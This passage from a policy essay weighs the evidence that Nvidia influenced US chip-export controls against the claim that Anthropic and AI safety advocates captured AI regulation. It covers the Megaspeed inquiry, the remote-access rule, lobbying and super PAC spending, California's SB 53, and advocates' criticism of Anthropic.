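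This makes the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule look more important than it did in 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a former Biden security official who thinks the withdrawal mattered more than any sale to China, because Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were importing about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. Parekh himself defends Nvidia, arguing that the company legally used a rental loophole that the government chose to leave open. He's right that using a legal route is no offence, but the question of capture is whether Nvidia helped to keep that route open.

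Some of Megaspeed's chips may also have gone to China illegally. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The most serious allegation of influence is that Commerce stopped investigating Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. Stanciuc (2026) relays this account from the New York Times in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive that June. The general counsel contacted the investigators in August and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, according to New York Times reporting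 summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The case later moved to the Justice Department.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a different account in a joint statement of 16 November. They said that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June interview, and that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The statement does not mention the lawyer's contact. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it complied with export law. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would cooperate with any inquiry.

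A lawyer may ask an agency about a case that involves a client's customer, and a transfer to criminal prosecutors can make a case more serious. But if investigators dropped a sound case because Nvidia called, that would be corrosive capture of enforcement, and much clearer evidence of capture than a friendly meeting at the White House. Nobody has published documents that show which happened. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

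### Policy after Huang's resignation

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Nvidia's influence meets part of this definition. The company lobbied against chip-export controls, and in 2025 the Trump administration reversed its restrictions on selling the H20 to China after Jensen Huang met the president. That December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. It is harder to show that Nvidia's lobbying caused these decisions, or that they harmed the public interest. Nvidia argues that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics say they strengthen China's military and its AI industry.

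On 16 November BIS filed a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users.

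The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS, according to BIS's own press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

Huang may have been holding the rule back. In May 2025 the government promised to replace the Diffusion Rule, and the replacement arrived within about a week of his departure. The officials who wrote it bypassed the department that Nvidia's lawyer reportedly called several times a day. This is the best circumstantial evidence that Nvidia's influence made a difference.

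The timing has another explanation. The midterm elections had just taken place, lawyers expected intense scrutiny from the new Congress, and the Megaspeed reports had made the old policy embarrassing to defend. The rule also changes how chip factories must vet the companies whose chips they make, so officials almost certainly did not draft all of it in a week. Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected parts of it. On this reading, Nvidia never controlled the policy, and the scandal strengthened officials who already wanted to change it.

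Huang's return offers a partial test of whether his standing with Trump is enough to control export policy. Nvidia had reinstated him by 25 November, and that standing had evidently survived his absence. He told senators that Trump called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let administration officials reassure the board about taking him back. If his standing were enough, the rule should have weakened when he returned. Instead, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) described tighter policy as lasting, and cited a report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. But the test covers less than two weeks, and BIS can still grant licences generously. The administration was also preparing to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among its "national champions", which could bring faster export approvals.

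Congress is also still working on chip-export legislation. Bessent said in mid-November that existing rules were enough if officials enforced them, while Bloomberg reported that a bipartisan bill on chips and chipmaking equipment could pass within weeks. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would put limits on rented chips into law. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it and the MATCH Act as legislation to come. Lutnick is the witness best placed to explain why the replacement rule took so long, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for him if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

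The two readings are compatible. An industry can delay a rule for a long time without being able to stop it once further delay becomes politically damaging, and weak capture would look much like that. But the case for capture still needs evidence that the rule was ready, or nearly ready, and that Nvidia got someone to hold it. The November events cannot provide that evidence.

### The government as a player

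Lincicome thinks the government's financial interest in chip sales is a larger problem than who has captured the regulator. He argues that a regulator deciding whether a chip sale threatens national security should not also collect a commission on it, because the commission gives the regulator a reason to approve the sale even if nobody lobbies. He applies the same argument to the 41 companies in which the government has agreed to take equity stakes since June 2025. Lincicome wants the government to sell the stakes, end the revenue arrangements, restrict officials' investments and limit export controls to the most serious items.

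Lincicome's argument accounts for influence running in both directions, which the ordinary idea of capture explains poorly. Trump said that the revenue share was his own idea, and Nvidia haggled over it. But the argument does not explain the rental loophole, since the government collected a percentage of licensed sales to China and no similar share on chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia.

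## Does Nvidia's record clear AI safety advocates of the charge?

Nvidia's record cannot clear AI safety advocates, because two industries can capture different sets of rules. If Nvidia's lobbying succeeded, that would make Sacks's accusation slightly more plausible, because it would show that AI companies can influence this government's decisions. Judging the accusation requires looking at what Anthropic and the safety advocates asked for and got.

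The counter-charge is more damaging to Sacks as a critic of capture. He told people to distrust Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic stood to profit from them. Nvidia stood to profit from chip exports, yet he sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. He could reply that he opposes government control in both cases and that lifting a control isn't capture. That is consistent only if corrosive capture, in which industry gets regulation weakened, doesn't count. He would still have to explain why a commercial motive discredits Anthropic's argument but not Nvidia's.

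### The money on each side

In the last quarter of 2025, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and Trump approved exports of the H200. Nvidia reported spending $1.44 million on federal lobbying that quarter, according to the investor data site Quiver Quantitative, and listed the Chip Security Act and the defence bill among the subjects. Anthropic spent $1.1 million that quarter, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

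By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, which contradicts its headline's claim about OpenAI. Meta spent $5.99 million, more than the three combined.

These filings leave a lot out. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, puts Nvidia's own lobbying at $4.97 million for 2025, but could not trace $3.7 million of the $10.5 million that CBS attributed to the effort Nvidia's general counsel helped direct. The lobbying totals also exclude gifts. Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom, about five times its 2025 lobbying, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Occhino (2026) in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump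 'made the deal' to restore him*. Comparing only lobbying budgets therefore understates what Nvidia spent on its standing with the president, though the gift does not prove that the company bought a decision.

Both AI camps spend far more on elections than on lobbying, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a federal law overriding state rules, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

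The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Other donors had supplied more than $60 million by the end of June, so the network is not simply a branch of Anthropic, though it would have much less money without the company.

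Anthropic barred the group from using its gifts to influence elections, but a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. One of the network's super PACs also planned advertisements praising Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, for supporting chip export controls, according to The Spokesman-Review.

| Money | Nvidia | Safety side | OpenAI and the light-regulation side |
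|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | $1.25 million | $1.97 million (Anthropic) | $1.2 million (OpenAI) |
| Election-cycle fundraising | Began setting up an employee-funded committee in August 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 (Public First Action) | About $100 million at launch (Leading the Future) |

Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of which side voters preferred.

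### What each side got

Anthropic has had fewer successes than Nvidia, at least in Washington.

| What Anthropic supported | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, with tighter limits | The administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| Defeat of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the freeze in July 2025 |
| SB 53 | California enacted it in September 2025 |
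| GAIN AI Act | Congress left it out of the NDAA in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Not yet law |

A vote of 99 to 1 can't owe much to one company's lobbying, so Anthropic's clearest win is a California law. Anthropic also got the rule it wanted on remote access in November 2026, but that came after the Megaspeed scandal. Nvidia had more success partly because its task was easier. It mostly needed the president to relax a rule or Congress to do nothing, while Anthropic mostly needed new laws.

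In June 2026 BIS applied export controls to Anthropic. The company released its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, on a Tuesday, and that Friday it received a private letter from BIS restricting access by foreigners, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not easily verify who its users were, and it took the model offline. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, connects the letter to a worry about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

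Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, told Schneider that the situation was "insane". Canadians could not use the models, while the chips that make such models could still reach China through loopholes. This contrast counts against the claim that Anthropic has captured its regulator, but BIS had treated Nvidia in much the same way over the H20. Nvidia waited about three months for a reversal, compared with 19 days for Anthropic. Like Nvidia, Anthropic could not prevent a very costly decision.

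In July, Anthropic said that governments should ultimately have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It was asking for a more formal version of the power that BIS had just used against it.

### Are chip controls themselves rent-seeking?

The best reply to the counter-charge is that the export controls protect American AI companies, so Nvidia is fighting a privilege rather than a public safeguard. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, made this argument in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* in November 2026. He blames the controls partly on "corporate rent-seeking", the pursuit of profit through government favour, by a few big American firms that want protection from foreign competitors. If he is right, the controls are a barrier to entry and the frontier labs are behind it.

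American AI labs could gain from export controls. Developers need chips both to train models and to serve them to customers, so a Chinese developer with fewer chips will release weaker models, release them later or serve fewer people. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, as putting the best Chinese models eight to ten months behind the American frontier. While that gap lasts, American labs can charge more for abilities that nobody else sells. Once a Chinese company publishes a comparable model that anyone can download, the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. Controls that lengthen the gap are therefore worth money to American labs, and they may also ease the American chip shortage by keeping chips from going to China.

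Mueller shows a motive, but he calls the link between the controls and corporate lobbying "obvious" without documenting it. The dates count against the strongest version of his claim. The Biden controls began in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Anthropic set up its lobbying operation in 2023. Anthropic's lobbyists therefore cannot have started the controls, though the labs may have helped to keep and extend them.

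SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made a more specific case in its January 2025 analysis of the Diffusion Rule, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls – Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears*. The rule offered large cloud companies a general authorisation to build data centres across much of the world without a licence for each shipment. To keep it, a company had to hold at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and close allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. Microsoft, with its large American data centres, could meet those terms more easily than Oracle, which was expanding fast in Malaysia. Smaller and foreign cloud companies had to compete for chips under national caps.

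That is what entry-barrier capture would look like, though a rule can favour a company that never asked for it. The following month, Microsoft publicly urged the Trump administration to drop the caps, though it may have liked the authorisation while disliking the limits on its customers. SemiAnalysis was describing a cloud company's advantage, and the rule's terms don't connect that advantage to AI safety advocates.

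Many supporters of chip controls don't sell AI. The conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass back the three chip bills in the Senate's defence package, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and all three bills advanced from the House Foreign Affairs Committee with support from both parties. This doesn't rule out rent-seeking, because sincere supporters can make a rule that profits others look respectable. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that bans on Sunday liquor sales were supported both by Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and by bootleggers who wanted the business. To show that the AI labs' support for chip controls was decisive, Mueller would need evidence that lawmakers would have dropped the controls without it.

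The labs' behaviour doesn't fit his theory well. If a shortage of chips in China protects every American lab, OpenAI and Google should want the controls about as much as Anthropic does. Yet they stayed in the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbied against the three bills, while Anthropic quit over the bills in September 2026. Other interests could explain this, since OpenAI and Google both do business abroad and Google designs AI chips. OpenAI's position has also changed. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that after a news story about the company's changing stance, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asked colleagues what its policy on chip exports was.

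Anthropic also takes a risk by opposing Nvidia. It runs some of its models on Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. Nvidia cannot meet demand for its chips, so it could put other customers ahead of Anthropic. But Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, and it may expect to gain more from weaker Chinese competition than it would lose by annoying Nvidia. The risk is some evidence that Anthropic sincerely believes in the policy it supports, even if it also stands to profit from that policy.

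### Who pays for SB 53?

California's SB 53 is the best test of Sacks's accusation, because Anthropic endorsed it and it became law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

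The computing threshold excludes most startups. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That price will fall as chips improve, and smaller companies will cross the threshold, but the heavier duties won't apply to them until their revenue passes $500 million.

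Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious safety incidents. The law doesn't require a licence or give any official the power to hold back a model. Only large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

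So the law puts most of its costs on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others, and very little on the startups that Sacks said he was defending. The charge is stronger when it concerns competition among the large companies. Anthropic had a published safety policy from 2023, so a duty to publish one cost it less than it cost a rival starting from nothing. Economists call seeking this kind of advantage "raising rivals' costs." The advantage here is small, because OpenAI and Google had published similar policies before the law passed, and writing such a document is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue.

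The evidence from SB 53 doesn't cover everything Anthropic has proposed since. By July 2026 the company was saying that transparency alone was insufficient and wanted mandatory testing, independent evaluation and civil penalties. Complying with those rules would cost more, and whether they would keep out competitors depends on whom they exempt.

### Safety advocates against Anthropic

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their criticism suggests that they and Anthropic were not pursuing one strategy. Under the bill, the outside evaluators who check models would need no licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that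 it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a narrow version of the power Anthropic had endorsed in July. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The leak does give people a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is mostly the opposite of the one Sacks alleges. Drafting a weak federal law and using it to displace state laws is closer to corrosive capture than to building a barrier against startups. The bill may also have conflicted with the aims of Public First Action, which Anthropic funds. When Anthropic announced its first gift to the group, it said the group's priorities included opposing any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

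The break became much more public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's IPO. The Center for AI Safety, a leading advocacy and research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

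Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so the total doesn't measure opinion among safety advocates. The organiser's role is stronger evidence, because a front group for Anthropic would be unlikely to attack the company just before its share sale.

The advocates are not fully independent. Public First Action takes Anthropic's money, and people move between safety organisations and the labs. Sincere campaigners can also help a company they dislike, as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers. But under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires intent and action by the industry itself, so anyone accusing the whole safety movement has to show that companies directed its demands or used them to obtain a particular rule. Anthropic's gifts are a reason to examine Public First Action closely, but not evidence against researchers who take no money from the company and want stricter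 rules than it does.

### Safety advocates against chip controls

The counter-charge usually assumes that selling fewer chips to China makes the world safer. Some people who worry about AI risk doubt this. They think that if AI far more capable than humans is near, the best hope is for America and China to agree to stop or slow down together. On this view, chip controls make China's leaders more suspicious and less willing to negotiate. A larger American lead could also make Washington less willing to sign, because an agreement on equal terms would mean giving up more. China would be unlikely to accept a deal that kept it in second place.

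McGuire argues that a lead in AI lets a country be cautious. Good AI regulation takes time to design, and mistakes will slow American companies down. A country that is far ahead can accept that delay, but one that is level with its rival will rush. His argument depends on the government using the time to regulate. If the labs use it to build more powerful systems sooner, the lead doesn't make anyone safer.

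The GAIN AI Act favoured American buyers, including the frontier labs whose work safety advocates want to slow down. An advocate could reasonably support the act to hold back Chinese developers or oppose it because it would speed up American ones.
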